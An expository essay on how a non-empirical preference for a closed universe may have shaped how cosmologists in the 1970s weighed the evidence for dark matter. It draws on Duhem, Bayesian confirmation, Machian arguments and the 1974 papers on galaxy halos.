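# When a non-empirical preference, such as one for a closed universe, may shape the assessment of theories

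## How background assumptions connect data to theories

A background assumption is a claim that scientists hold fixed while they use data to judge a hypothesis. An astronomer who calculates a galaxy's mass from the speed of its stars, for example, assumes the law of gravity. Most of these claims are well supported by data, but some have much less support, and scientists hold them largely because they find them philosophically satisfying or beautiful. Philosophers of science disagree about whether, and under what conditions, such a preference may affect how strongly a scientist believes a theory.

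Cosmology in the 1970s is a fairly clean example. Astronomers had found that the orbital speeds of gas in spiral galaxies stayed roughly level far from the centre, where there is little starlight, instead of dropping as expected. They had also found that galaxies in clusters moved too fast for the gravity of the visible matter to hold the clusters together. Both findings could mean that galaxies contain a great deal of unseen matter, now called dark matter.

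In *Evidential Reconfiguration as Bayesian Confirmation For Dark Matter*, the philosopher Simon Allzén (2026) argues that astronomers and cosmologists largely agreed on these observations but disagreed about how strongly they supported unseen mass. Vera Rubin, who measured many of the orbital speeds, later recalled that in 1977 many astronomers still hoped to do without dark matter. Cosmologists were more receptive, which Allzén attributes partly to a view many of them held that the universe ought to be closed, meaning that space curves back on itself and has a finite volume. A closed universe needs far more matter than anyone had found (the best estimates reached only 10 to 20% of the required density), and no measurement of the time could settle whether the universe was closed. This raises the question of whether the cosmologists were reasoning well or reading their wishes into the data.

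### Duhem's point

The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in *Physical Theory and Experiment* that nobody in physics can set theory aside while observing, because without it a physicist cannot adjust an instrument or interpret a single reading. He was answering the nineteenth-century physiologist Claude Bernard, who advised roughly that scientists may use a theory to suggest an experiment but must set it aside while they observe. Duhem's argument also counts against the suggestion that both groups should have put their expectations aside and looked at the facts.

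Duhem argued that a physicist never tests one hypothesis alone, a conclusion philosophers still debate. To get a prediction from a hypothesis, she has to combine it with other claims about her instruments and the rest of physics. If the prediction fails, she learns that the hypothesis or at least one of the other claims is false, but not which. Duhem compared her to a doctor, who has to guess the location of an illness from symptoms that affect the whole body because he cannot take the patient apart and inspect each piece, as a watchmaker can with a stopped watch. One might add that two doctors who know different things about the patient's past can reasonably take the same fever as a sign of different illnesses.

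Astronomers had faced this problem before, also with unseen mass. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* recounts how Uranus failed to follow the orbit that Newton's theory predicted. Adams and Leverrier kept Newton's theory and gave up the assumption that the solar system had only seven planets, and their calculations led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. When Mercury's orbit also differed from the predictions, astronomers again posited a new planet, which they called Vulcan. Vulcan did not exist, and the anomaly had no satisfactory explanation until Einstein replaced Newton's theory with general relativity. Nobody could have determined in advance, from the positions of the two planets alone, which anomaly was evidence for a new planet and which was evidence against Newton's theory.

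The galaxy data also depend on background assumptions. If gas moves in a circle of radius r at speed v, and Newton's law holds, then the mass inside the circle is about v²r/G, where G is the gravitational constant. If the speed stays the same as r doubles, the enclosed mass doubles too, even where there is almost no light. This inference assumes that the orbits are circular and that Newton's law holds at distances where nobody had tested it separately. For clusters, astronomers must also assume that the galaxies have settled into a stable group. If the galaxies are flying apart instead, their high speeds are evidence that the cluster is breaking up and no longer support the case for hidden mass.

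Scholars disagree about how much follows from this. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended Duhem's point from physics to all knowledge, and some sociologists of science concluded that social and political interests do much to determine which belief scientists give up. Larry Laudan replied that they had inferred a far stronger claim from a weak one. That seems right as far as it goes, because Duhem's argument establishes that scientists need something besides the data, but not that anything will do. It is harder to say what they may use. Helen Longino later built an account of objectivity around the background beliefs that fill the gap between data and theory.

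### What it takes to close the universe

The cosmologists' preference concerned a quantity of matter, and one equation connects that quantity to the shape of space. It holds for a universe that is, on large scales, the same everywhere and in every direction. With no cosmological constant (a term that comes in below), Antoniou and Fay, in *Whence the Desire to Close the Universe?*, write this Friedmann equation as

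H² = (8πG/3)ρ − kc²/a²

Here H is the rate of expansion, ρ the average density, c the speed of light, and a the scale factor, which grows as the distances between galaxies grow. The number k stands for curvature: positive for closed space, zero for flat and negative for open. Setting k to zero and solving for ρ gives the critical density:

ρ_c = 3H²/8πG

At today's expansion rate, the critical density given in *Big-Bang Cosmology* (Olive and Peacock, 2019) is equivalent to five or six hydrogen atoms per cubic metre.

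Cosmologists write Ω for the actual density divided by the critical one. Dividing the Friedmann equation by H² and rearranging gives

Ω − 1 = kc²/(a²H²)

so Ω − 1 always has the same sign as k. If Ω is above 1, space is closed. It has a finite volume and no edge, like the surface of a ball with one more dimension, and the angles of a large triangle add up to more than 180 degrees. If Ω is exactly 1, space is flat and school geometry holds. Below 1 it is open, and the angles of a triangle fall short of 180 degrees.

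Whether the expansion ever stops is tied to the curvature, for the same reason that a ball thrown upwards either falls back or escapes. In a closed universe, gravity stops the expansion and reverses it. Krauss and Turner, in *Geometry and Destiny*, give the maximum size of a closed universe containing only matter as Ω/(Ω − 1) times its present size, or 11 times for Ω = 1.1. An open universe expands for ever. A flat one does too, but the speeds at which its galaxies separate fall towards zero.

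The word "close" caused some confusion. Antoniou and Fay point out that several prominent cosmologists who wanted enough mass to close the universe would have been content with a flat one, so their preference is best read as one for Ω ≥ 1. They also found cosmologists who favoured an open universe, and they doubt there was ever a consensus.

Geometry no longer determines whether a universe expands forever or collapses if there is a cosmological constant, an energy of empty space that does not thin out as space expands. Krauss and Turner worked through the consequences a year after two teams had reported that the expansion is speeding up. By the time the closed universe with Ω = 1.1 has grown elevenfold, its matter has thinned by a factor of about 1,300. A positive constant equal to only a thousandth of today's matter density would dominate before then and keep the universe expanding forever,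 although it is closed. A negative constant would make even an open universe collapse.

The amount of matter does not settle the geometry of space either, because the cosmological constant also counts towards the total Ω. Assuming that space is flat, Olive and Peacock put matter at about 31.5% of the critical density and the energy of empty space at about 68.5%. Matter alone therefore falls well short of closing the universe, and the 1970s hope that it would be enough failed.

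Cosmologists are still working on the separate question of whether space has any curvature at all. They now quote the curvature as Ω_k, which is one minus the total Ω, so it is negative for a closed universe. According to Cortês, Lahav and Liddle (2026), in *Cosmological Parameters*, observations are consistent with flatness. *Intertwined Constraints in Extended Cosmologies* (2026) describes how an earlier release of the Planck satellite's data on the cosmic microwave background, when analysed on its own, favoured a closed universe at more than three standard deviations. That result is linked to a known anomaly in how strongly gravity appears to smear the pattern, and combinations with newer data show no significant curvature. *Stress-testing the spatially flat Universe* (2026) reports that more recent surveys of galaxies and supernovae mildly favour an open universe.

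### Where the background enters Bayes' theorem

Bayes' theorem is a rule for how confident a reasoner should be in a hypothesis once some evidence is in. Let h be the hypothesis that galaxies sit inside large halos of unseen matter, e the findings about spiral galaxies and clusters, and b the background assumptions. Then

Pr(h | e, b) = Pr(e | h, b) × Pr(h | b) / Pr(e | b)

Pr(h | b) is the prior, the confidence in h before the evidence. Pr(e | h, b) is a likelihood, which is how probable the evidence would be if h were true. Every term includes b, though it is easy to overlook. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation and Induction*, for example, omits it from most of its formulas for convenience.

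The theorem is easier to use with odds. The odds on h after the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the Bayes factor, Pr(e | h, b) / Pr(e | ¬h, b), where ¬h means that h is false. Some invented numbers will show where b can affect the result.

A scientist's confidence that the universe is closed affects the prior probability they give to halos. In this example, everyone agrees that halos have a 50% chance of existing if the universe reaches the critical density, because the missing matter must be somewhere and could be around galaxies. If the universe is below that density, the chance is 10%. A cosmologist who is 90% sure of closure then has a prior of 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.46. An astronomer who gives closure a 25% chance has a prior of 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.20.

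Background assumptions also affect the likelihoods. Suppose each of the two findings has a probability of 0.5 if there are halos and 0.25 if there are not. Each then has a Bayes factor of 2, and if they are treated as independent, their joint factor is 4. An astronomer who suspects that clusters have not reached equilibrium will think fast-moving galaxies just as probable without halos as with them. For this astronomer, the cluster finding has a Bayes factor of 1, and the joint factor drops to 2.

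Allzén gives more weight to a less familiar way a preference can enter, through the choice of which facts may bear on each other. Before 1974, orbital speeds in spiral galaxies and the missing mass in galaxy clusters belonged to different research problems, with their own methods and uncertainties. Two papers published that year tied both to one quantity, the amount of unseen matter per galaxy. On that model, one can use the mass missing in clusters to estimate the mass of the galaxies' halos of unseen matter, then use the halos to predict the orbital speeds. This is an admissible connection, meaning a link between two claims that a framework allows to count. If it raises the probability of level orbital speeds, given halos and the cluster finding, from 0.5 to 0.8, the joint Bayes factor rises from 4 to 6.4 without any new observation.

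| Who is judging | Prior | Bayes factor | Confidence in halos afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmologist who expects closure | 0.46 | 4 | 0.77 |
| Astronomer who does not | 0.20 | 4 | 0.50 |
| The same astronomer, doubting that clusters have settled | 0.20 | 2 | 0.33 |
| The same astronomer, accepting the link between the findings | 0.20 | 6.4 | 0.62 |

Formally, the link is just one more fact about likelihoods, namely the likelihood of both findings together. But someone must first decide that the two findings belong in one calculation, and the preference for a closed universe plausibly influenced that decision. Cosmologists adding up the mass of the whole universe had much more reason to consider spirals and clusters together than an astronomer studying the gas in one spiral.

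The distinction affects how long a disagreement lasts. Good enough data will outweigh a difference in priors. With a Bayes factor of 100, for example, the cosmologist ends at a probability of 0.99 and the astronomer at 0.96. A disagreement over which facts bear on each other can persist, because the two sides may assign different Bayes factors to the same data.

### Four things a preference can do

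Suppose a cosmologist wants the universe to be closed. Her preference can affect her work in several ways, and she may not be able to tell by introspection which of them is happening.

She might treat it as evidence that counts towards halos, much as a measurement would. Allzén denies that the cosmologists did this, or that they should have. On his reading, closure constrained their assessment by limiting which models they took seriously and which inferences they thought worth drawing, while the support itself came from the observations.

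A preference for a closed universe might guide only what a scientist works on. When the Princeton physicists Peebles and Partridge wrote in 1967 that they were keen to learn whether the universe had enough matter to be closed, they were identifying a question worth answering. A scientist can spend years on such a question without becoming more confident of the answer. Philosophers call this kind of work pursuit and distinguish it from belief.

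The remaining possibility is plain bias, where she believes what she would like to be true and is less critical of data that support it. Bernard had warned of observers who want to see only confirmation of their theory in their results. In the 1950s this worry extended to cosmology as a whole. Ferreira, Wolf and Read (2025) recount in *The Spectre of Underdetermination in Modern Cosmology* that Gerald Whitrow argued that opinion and personal taste have no place in science, and that cosmology was therefore not yet a science. Hermann Bondi replied that scientists in a young field may disagree as much as they like, provided they agree on how to decide who is right.

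The dispute is over where constraint ends and the other three begin, and the arithmetic does little to settle it. In the example above, the expectation of closure raised the prior from 0.20 to 0.46, which multiplies the odds on halos by about 3.4. A telescope observation with a Bayes factor of 3.4, or a strong enough prejudice, would have had the same effect. A legitimate constraint must therefore differ from evidence or bias in where the preference came from and how its holders treat it. Allzén tests for these differences by asking for independent motivation, a record of joining separate phenomena into a supported framework, and openness to revision.

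Real texts are also hard to classify. Allzén quotes Steven Weinberg's 1972 textbook as an example of the preference for a closed universe. Weinberg wrote that if one accepts that the expansion is slowing at a certain rate, then a large density of matter must lie somewhere outside the normal galaxies, "But where?" Yet he called that rate a "result" and accepted it only tentatively. His reasoning would be the same whether the premise came from a shaky measurement or a philosophical preference for closed space, so judging the cosmologists requires knowing why they wanted a closed universe.

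## Why some physicists wanted a closed universe

The oldest reason for wanting a closed universe grew out of a puzzle about inertia, a body's resistance to changes in its motion. When a car takes a bend too fast, its passengers feel pushed outwards. Newton thought that such forces appear when a body accelerates relative to absolute space, which would exist even if it were empty. The Austrian physicist Ernst Mach replied that people only ever observe motion relative to other bodies, and suggested that the forces have something to do with the distant stars. Einstein named this idea Mach's principle, and physicists have since stated it in many ways. Antoniou and Fay cite an interview in which Roger Penrose recalled a car journey with the cosmologist Dennis Sciama, who attributed the force to the fixed stars whenever a bend threw them sideways.

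Einstein and the Princeton physicist John Wheeler used Mach's principle to argue for a closed universe, while Sciama and Hermann Bondi thought it implied a flat one. Robert Dicke, also at Princeton, favored a flat universe because he distrusted coincidences.

### A space without an edge

Einstein hoped that general relativity, his theory of gravity, would trace all inertia to matter. The theory's equations connect the curvature of spacetime with the matter in it, but they allow many solutions for the same matter. To pick one, physicists usually have to add boundary conditions, which state what spacetime is like infinitely far away. When Einstein calculated the planets' orbits in 1915, he assumed that spacetime becomes flat far from the sun, so a body there would keep moving in a straight line at constant speed.

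Assuming that spacetime is flat at infinity works for the solar system, where "infinitely far away" just means a long way from the sun, and there are plenty of stars farther out. But there is nothing beyond the universe as a whole. *Selected solutions of Einstein's field equations* explains that a flat boundary then introduces a standard of unaccelerated motion that has no connection with matter, which is more or less what Mach had objected to in Newton.

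*Einstein's 1917 Static Model of the Universe* (O'Raifeartaigh, O'Keeffe and colleagues, 2017) reviews the paper in which Einstein proposed a closed universe. He held that a body has inertia only relative to other bodies, so its inertia must fall to zero if it is far enough from all of them. But if spacetime were flat far from all matter, a single body in an otherwise empty universe would have almost as much inertia as it has now.

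Einstein first tried a different boundary, at which some components of the gravitational field shrink to zero and others become infinite, so that a body there would lose its inertia. The Dutch astronomer Willem de Sitter objected that spacetime looks much the same around the farthest visible stars as it does here. To explain this, Einstein had to suppose huge masses beyond everything astronomers could see. De Sitter called these masses "supernatural" and thought they amounted to absolute space under another name. Mach's principle had thus led Einstein to posit unseen mass, wrongly, more than half a century before the dispute over dark matter. In November 1916 Einstein conceded that his emphasis on boundary conditions had been "purely a matter of taste", though he still wondered whether there could be a universe in which all inertia comes from matter.

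By February 1917 he thought he had found one. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Inertia should come entirely from matter.
2. If space is infinite, general relativity needs boundary conditions at infinity.
3. The boundary conditions that fit the observed stars give bodies some inertia that does not come from matter.
4. A closed space has no edge, so it needs no boundary conditions at infinity.

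Einstein therefore proposed that space is closed. Even if all four premises are true, a closed space removes only one source of inertia without matter, and there could be others. De Sitter soon showed that Einstein's 1917 equations also have a solution that contains no matter. One could also reject the first premise. De Sitter preferred to describe only a limited part of the universe and to set the conditions at its edge case by case. Einstein admitted that nobody could refute this position, but he found it hard to give up on the question so soon.

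He had another reason for believing in a closed universe, which depended on a false assumption. In 1917 he took the universe to be static, and he added the cosmological constant to his equations to keep it that way. Since the critical density is proportional to H², it is zero in a static universe, and any matter at all exceeds it. Einstein told the readers of his popular book on relativity in 1918 that if the average density of matter differs from zero, however slightly, the universe must be finite. In his static model, the density ρ determines the radius R of space:

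1/R² = 4πGρ/c²

Thinner matter makes the universe larger but never infinite. This reason no longer held once astronomers discovered the expansion, because an expanding universe is closed only if it contains enough matter. Einstein nonetheless repeated in 1934 that general relativity could satisfy Mach's principle only if space was closed. He later lost faith in the principle. *Einstein's impact on the physics of the twentieth century* quotes a 1954 letter in which he wrote that one should no longer speak of it at all.

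### Wheeler's missing proof

By then Wheeler had taken up the argument. In the 1940s he and Richard Feynman had worked on a version of electromagnetism in which all light needs both an emitter and an absorber. He liked Mach's principle as the equivalent for gravity, because it holds that a body needs other matter to have inertia. Antoniou and Fay follow his thinking through the notebooks he kept in 1953, when he taught Princeton's first course on general relativity.

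Wheeler told his class that matter determines the geometry of spacetime uniquely only when space closes up on itself. He repeatedly reminded himself to look for a proof but did not find one. John von Neumann had no intuition about the question, and Hermann Weyl, whom Wheeler admired greatly, was inclined to find the idea completely unconvincing. Wheeler noted that he still leaned towards Einstein's view. When students asked whether an expanding universe had enough matter to be closed, he gave the principle priority over the measured density.

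Wheeler also had his own argument, that if a body's inertia is the sum of influences from all the matter in the universe, that sum has to be finite. He assumed that the influence of a piece of matter falls with the square of its distance. If the space around the body is divided into concentric shells of equal thickness, the volume of a shell grows with the square of its distance. In an infinite universe of even density, every shell therefore contributes the same amount, and the total is infinite. In a closed universe the number of shells is finite, so the total is too.

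But influences take time to travel. If the universe has a finite age, only matter whose influence has had time to arrive can affect a body, so the sum of these influences may well be finite whether space is closed, flat or open. In a closed universe that lasted long enough, influences could also circle space and arrive again, so the same matter might count repeatedly. Antoniou and Fay think the argument might work better as a case for a limit in time than for a limit in space. Wheeler saw part of the problem and wrote a note in the margin to find out whether light ever gets across the universe. In 1959 he and his colleagues were still debating whether the influences should act instantly or after a delay.

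The idea spread anyway. In *Closing in on the Cosmos*, the historian de Swart (2019) quotes Wheeler explaining in 1958 that by "Einstein's theory" he meant the equations together with the claim that the universe is closed. In 1962 Wheeler described Mach's principle as the requirement that the universe be closed. Many of his students became prominent in the field. Someone who learned relativity this way could easily have taken closed space for part of the theory, although Wheeler, its main advocate, was still looking for a proof.

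### The same principle, a different shape

The other Machian argument is about how much matter there is. Wheeler gave a simple version in a talk in Tokyo in autumn 1953. Sciama had published a similar derivation earlier that year, and Weyl had described the same relation in 1924.

An accelerating electric charge exerts a force that weakens in proportion to distance, which is much slower than the usual weakening with the square of distance. Suppose that gravity has a force like this too. If a body of mass m accelerates at a rate a relative to the rest of the universe, then each mass m_k at a distance r_k resists with a force G m m_k a/(c²r_k). Adding these up gives

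F = ma × (G/c²) Σ m_k/r_k

By Newton's second law, it takes a force of ma to accelerate the body. Distant matter therefore accounts for all of the body's inertia if everything after the multiplication sign equals 1. For a universe with a total mass M at a typical distance R, that means

GM/(Rc²) ≈ 1

The volume of the shells grows with the square of their distance, but the force weakens only in proportion to distance, so far shells contribute more than near ones. In Lightman's *Interview of Dennis Sciama* (1989), Sciama said the main contribution would come from galaxies too distant to see with telescopes.

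Sciama turned the rough relation into an exact condition. He assumed that matter has an even density ρ and that matter at distance r recedes at a speed r/τ, where τ is 1/H. He left out everything that recedes faster than light, so his sum stops at r = cτ:

(G/c²) ∫ (ρ/r) 4πr² dr, from 0 to cτ, = 2πGρτ²

Setting this equal to 1 gives Sciama's condition, 2πGρτ² = 1. The critical density satisfies nearly the same equation, (8/3)πGρτ² = 1, so Sciama's density is 4/3 of the critical one. Taken literally, this would mean an Ω of 1.33 and a closed universe, but the factor of 4/3 probably means very little, because his model was a deliberately simple stand-in for a theory he had not yet built, and its assumptions differ from those behind the Friedmann equation.

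Sciama preferred a flat universe, with Ω = 1, because of an argument about energy. In his model, the energy needed to free a particle from the gravity of everything else equals its rest energy, mc², so its total energy is zero. In the Newtonian counterpart of an expanding universe, flat space also corresponds to zero total energy, because kinetic and gravitational energy cancel. Sciama thought that if gravity gives matter its inertia, it would be natural for these two energies to balance. He told Lightman that other people had perhaps preferred the flat model for similar reasons.

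This is suggestive at best, and Bondi had a clearer argument. He looked at the number 4πGρτ², which connects the strength of gravity with the density and expansion of the universe. If inertia really comes from distant matter in the way Sciama described, this number should stay the same as the universe ages. Matter thins out as a⁻³, and τ is a/ȧ, where ȧ is the speed at which the scale factor a grows. Therefore

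4πGρτ² ∝ 1/(aȧ²)

For this to be constant, ȧ has to fall as 1/√a, so a grows as t^(2/3). A flat universe of matter with no cosmological constant expands this way, and cosmologists call it the Einstein–de Sitter model.

One can also see this without solving for a, since 4πGρτ² is just Ω multiplied by 3/2. Bondi's condition is therefore that Ω must never change. In a closed universe of matter, Ω rises without limit as the expansion slows to a halt. In an open one it falls towards zero. Only a universe with Ω = 1 keeps the same value. (The steady-state theory, which Bondi had helped to invent, also meets the condition, because in it the universe looks the same at all times. Observations told heavily against that theory in the 1960s.)

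Wheeler claimed that GM/(Rc²) ≈ 1 fitted his closed universe because it holds when that universe reaches its maximum size. But the mass of a closed universe of matter stays the same while its radius changes, so the ratio differs at other times. He did not explain why the relation should hold only at the maximum.

De Swart describes Sciama's reasoning as similar to Wheeler's, but Antoniou and Fay disagree, and they seem to be right. Einstein's argument depends on space having no boundary, which is true of any closed universe, whatever its density. Bondi's argument depends on the density, and no closed universe of matter meets its requirement. Although the two arguments begin from the same principle, they do not together make a stronger case for closure, because anyone who accepts Bondi's has a reason to reject Einstein's conclusion.

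Mach's principle has no agreed meaning. Bondi and Samuel list eleven versions in *The Lense-Thirring Effect and Mach's Principle*. One is that the universe is spatially closed, which turns Einstein's conclusion into a definition. Another is that 4πGρτ² is a definite number of order one. Two others predict opposite rotations for a gyroscope carried around the earth's equator. A cosmologist who appealed to Mach therefore had to choose a version first, and that choice could settle the shape of space. Sciama eventually lost hope of a unique answer after Robert Gilman and then Derek Raine found that open, flat and closed models could all count as Machian.

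### Dicke's suspicious coincidence

Dicke was interested in Mach's principle too, but his argument about the shape of space does not use it. It starts from the fact that a universe close to flat tends to become less so. Dividing the Friedmann equation by its density term and rearranging gives

1 − 1/Ω = 3kc²/(8πGρa²)

The left side measures how far Ω has departed from 1. On the right, only ρ and a change with time. The density of matter falls as a⁻³, so the departure grows in proportion to a while matter dominates. Radiation dominated the early universe, and its density falls as a⁻⁴, so the departure then grew as a².

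Suppose that Ω is 0.1 today, which is about what the observations suggested. The left side is then −9. When the universe was a thousandth of its present size, the left side was about −0.009, so Ω was about 0.991. Before that, radiation dominated. The lightest elements formed when the universe was smaller by another factor of ten million, about a ten-billionth of its present size. The left side was then smaller by a factor of 10¹⁴, so Ω differed from 1 by roughly one part in 10¹⁶. Even a universe that is far from flat today would therefore have had to start out almost perfectly flat. Dicke and Peebles made the same point in 1979, though their figure for how far matter outweighed curvature was somewhat less extreme, at 10¹⁴.

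Dicke had first published the problem in his lectures of 1969. He calculated that if the early fireball had expanded 0.1 per cent faster, the universe would now be expanding about 3,000 times as fast as it is. If it had expanded 0.1 per cent slower, the universe would have reached only three millionths of its present radius before collapsing, too soon for any stars to form.

If the expansion rate is 0.1 per cent too low, H² is about 0.2 per cent too low, so the left side of the equation starts at 0.002. The expansion stops when H reaches zero, which makes Ω infinite and the left side 1, an increase by a factor of 500. While radiation dominates, the left side grows as the square of the universe's size, so the universe needs to grow only √500 times, or about 22 times, before it stops expanding.

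Dicke was suspicious of the timing as well as the sensitivity to small changes. If matter makes up 10% of the total today and curvature 90%, then curvature overtook matter when the universe was about a ninth of its present size. If a cosmological constant makes up the 90% instead, it overtook matter when the universe was about half its present size. Either way, something that had been negligible since the first minutes became dominant at roughly the time when galaxies, and later observers, appeared. Dicke and his colleagues found it hard to accept this as a coincidence. If space is flat and there is no cosmological constant, matter remains dominant, so there is no coincidence to explain.

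Antoniou and Fay argue that the existence of astronomers does not explain the coincidence, because astronomers could also exist in a flat universe with no changeover. This is their reply to the possible objection that astronomers can exist only at certain times, and so should not be surprised at when they find themselves. They are less convinced by Dicke's step from "finely balanced" to "implausible", which would have required probabilities for the different possible universes. Physicists later proposed inflation, a mechanism that pushes Ω towards 1.

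Peebles used the argument in a 1984 model of how galaxies form. He assumed that Ω was 1 and that the cosmological constant was negligible, because it would be a coincidence for the constant to be comparable to today's density of matter, which he called "not attractive". Measurements have since shown that space is flat or very nearly so, as he assumed, but also that the energy of empty space is only about twice the density of matter, which is the kind of coincidence he wanted to avoid.

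Dicke's reasoning does not favour an Ω slightly above 1 over one slightly below. He and Peebles left both possibilities open in 1979, because the early universe cannot have been perfectly balanced if matter later gathered into clumps. Yet a cosmologist who agreed with them could easily be mistaken for someone who wanted a closed universe. In one of the two 1974 papers on unseen mass, Ostriker, Peebles and Yahil even called a universe with Ω = 1 "just closed". This loose usage made little difference to the search for mass, since a flat universe and a barely closed one need almost the same amount. It matters more when judging why cosmologists favoured such a universe, because it groups together those who wanted a finite space, those who wanted zero total energy and those who distrusted coincidences.

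### How common was the preference?

De Swart finds that the preference for a closed universe was widespread and gave cosmologists a motive to combine separate observations of galaxies and clusters. Some of his evidence is cautiously worded. Wolfgang Rindler wrote in 1967 that there "might be" a philosophical preference for positive curvature, since such curvature would in some sense validate Mach's principle. Ostriker, Peebles and Yahil wrote that "some" people believed strongly in a just-closed universe for essentially non-experimental reasons, and referred readers to Wheeler. De Swart notes that the textbooks of the 1970s mostly dropped the older discussions of Mach, so younger cosmologists could pick up the preference without learning the reasons for it.

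Antoniou and Fay accept that many cosmologists preferred a closed universe, but argue that opinion was divided. Their most direct evidence is a 1981 letter to *Nature* in which David Lindley reported that the feeling among cosmologists was that the universe was open, with Ω perhaps between 0.1 and 0.5. This is almost the opposite of de Swart's account, although Lindley was writing several years after the papers de Swart discusses.

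By the end of 1974, Gott, Gunn and colleagues had published a strong case for an open universe in *An Unbound Universe?* (1974). The motions of galaxies in groups and clusters implied that galaxies supply only about 5% of the critical density, even counting the unseen mass around them. The amount of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, that survives between the stars set a low upper limit on the density, because nuclear reactions in a denser early universe would have used up more of it. Together with the ages of the oldest stars and elements, this evidence gave an Ω of 0.06 ± 0.02.

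They then asked where the missing mass could be if someone demanded "on theological or other grounds" that Ω be at least 1. They considered gravitational waves, neutrinos, hot gas and black holes, and found a problem with each. A dense background of very light particles, for example, would have made the early universe expand faster, and nuclear reactions would then probably have produced too much helium. They admitted there might be loopholes.

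De Swart takes the word "theological" as a sign of how strongly many cosmologists believed in a closed universe. Antoniou and Fay do not dispute this, but point out that the people who wrote the word favoured an open universe. The belief was familiar enough to joke about, but the joke does not show how many people held it.

The same paper does not easily fit any simple story in which the wish for a closed universe produced the belief in dark matter, because Gott and colleagues believed in both a great deal of unseen mass and an open universe. They accepted that galaxies have about 30 times more mass relative to their light in their outer parts than in their visible regions, and they suggested that very faint stars might account for the extra mass.

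TIME's *The Infinite Universe* reported that Gunn and Allan Sandage, a leading observer of the day, had separately announced that the universe would expand forever. But Beatrice Tinsley, who had worked on the 1974 paper with Gott and Gunn, wrote a few years later in Physics Today's *The cosmological constant and cosmological change* that newer data and theory had made the answer less clear.

Neither side of this dispute has a survey to cite, so both rely on quotations, which vary with where one looks. Several of the best-known statements about closing the universe come from colleagues at one university, since Wheeler, Dicke, Peebles, Partridge and Ostriker all worked at Princeton. It seems safest to say that the preference was common among relativists and in the Princeton circle, and that cosmologists as a whole had no settled view.

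Some cosmologists who expected a high density also had evidence for it. Peebles argued in 1974 that the smoothness of the cosmic microwave background meant that matter had started out very evenly spread, and that gravity could pull it together into galaxies and clusters fast enough only if Ω was close to 1. Ostriker, Peebles and Yahil mentioned this argument in their paper, alongside the deuterium evidence for a low density. A cosmologist who hoped for more matter in 1974 could have been motivated by Mach's ideas, by coincidences or by how galaxies form, and the published remarks rarely make clear which.

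## The view that such a preference can be a legitimate constraint

In 1974 two groups published a case for unseen mass based on a new link between old observations. Allzén argues that cosmologists could reasonably find this case stronger than astronomers did, because the cosmologists had defensible reasons to take the link seriously. He does not claim that they were right to expect a closed universe. To support his argument, he has to explain when such a preference may affect how a case is assessed, and how a link between known facts can add support without new measurements.

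### The two papers of 1974

One paper came from Princeton, where the astrophysicist Jeremiah Ostriker worked with James Peebles and Amos Yahil. Yahil had noticed that clusters of galaxies have no clear edge, and he wondered whether galaxies lacked one too. If so, anyone who measured a galaxy only as far out as its starlight would miss much of its mass. De Swart (2022), in *How dark matter came to matter*, describes how the three collected twelve estimates of galaxy masses, mostly from other people's work, and plotted each against the distance from the galaxy's centre to which it applied. The estimates relied on five methods:

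- The orbital speeds of gas in three nearby spirals gave 0.12, 0.18 and 0.25 trillion solar masses within 10, 20 and 30 kiloparsecs of the centre. (A kiloparsec is about 3,300 light years.)
- Two galaxies that orbit each other reveal their mass by their speeds.
- A large galaxy's gravity limits the size of the small satellite galaxies around it, so their sizes give an estimate of its mass.
- The expansion of the universe first carried the Milky Way and the Andromeda galaxy apart, but they are now approaching each other. Their combined mass must be large enough to have turned them round in the time available.
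- The speeds of galaxies in small groups gave about 2 trillion solar masses per galaxy, on scales of about 1,000 kiloparsecs.

The visible part of a galaxy ends at roughly 10 kiloparsecs, but the mass in the plot kept growing far beyond that. Ostriker, Peebles and Yahil concluded that giant spirals have a mass-to-light ratio of about 200, meaning 200 times as much mass per unit of light as the sun. They multiplied this by the light that galaxies emit per unit volume and got an average density of 2 × 10⁻³⁰ grams per cubic centimetre, or about 20% of the critical density, compared with 1% in a then-recent estimate.

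The other paper, *Dynamic evidence on massive coronas of galaxies* (1974), came from Jaan Einasto, Ants Kaasik and Enn Saar in Tartu, Soviet Estonia. They noted that clusters of galaxies do not contain enough hot gas to hold themselves together, and suggested that astronomers had underestimated the masses of the individual galaxies. To measure these masses beyond the visible stars, they used Einasto's earlier studies of how galaxies rotate and the motions of companions around 105 giant galaxies. A companion moves faster if there is more mass inside its orbit. They concluded that a "corona" of unknown origin surrounds each galaxy, with about ten times the mass and radius of its known stars. Allzén reports their mass-to-light ratios as about 100 for spirals and at least 120 for elliptical galaxies. They too put the matter in galaxies at 20% of the critical density.

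Both groups linked the level orbital speeds and the missing mass in clusters to the mass of a galaxy's halo, and both found only a fifth of the mass needed to close the universe. The Princeton paper nonetheless opened by suggesting that observations might be consistent with a just-closed universe. De Swart, Bertone and van Dongen (2017), in *How Dark Matter Came to Matter*, call this a "somewhat generous extrapolation" and take it as a sign of how desirable a closed universe was. Ostriker later told de Swart that people expected the total to keep rising until it reached Ω = 1, and that this was "a question of, kind of, belief".

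Closure seems to have mattered less in Tartu. Saar recalled that anyone who wrote a cosmological paper at the time had to estimate the average density. Einasto could not explain the fast rotation of Andromeda's outskirts with any known kind of star. Saar, a cosmologist, helped him by remarking that gravitating bodies normally have no borders. This background assumption made unseen mass easier to accept, but it was not a preference for a closed universe. Allzén himself notes that the Tartu paper put the problem of clusters first.

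The data behind the Princeton plot were uneven. One study of paired galaxies gave only 0.02 trillion solar masses, far less than the mass implied by rotation speeds at a similar distance. The paper did not discuss the conflict, and Yahil later said that the three had thought the result was wrong without knowing why. But they also left out some data from another study of pairs because the masses looked too high, so they did not only discard numbers that hurt their case. Peebles told de Swart that no single argument was compelling, but many pointed in the same direction.

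### Why many astronomers held back

An astronomer in 1974 could accept all the observations and still doubt the halos. The rotation curves, which plot orbital speed against distance from a galaxy's centre, stopped where the detectable gas did. Vera Rubin and Kent Ford wrote in 1970 that how to extend Andromeda's curve past the last measured point was a "matter of taste". According to de Swart and colleagues, many models in which the speeds eventually drop could fit the extended curves, and radio astronomers at Cambridge had found that Andromeda's speeds did drop.

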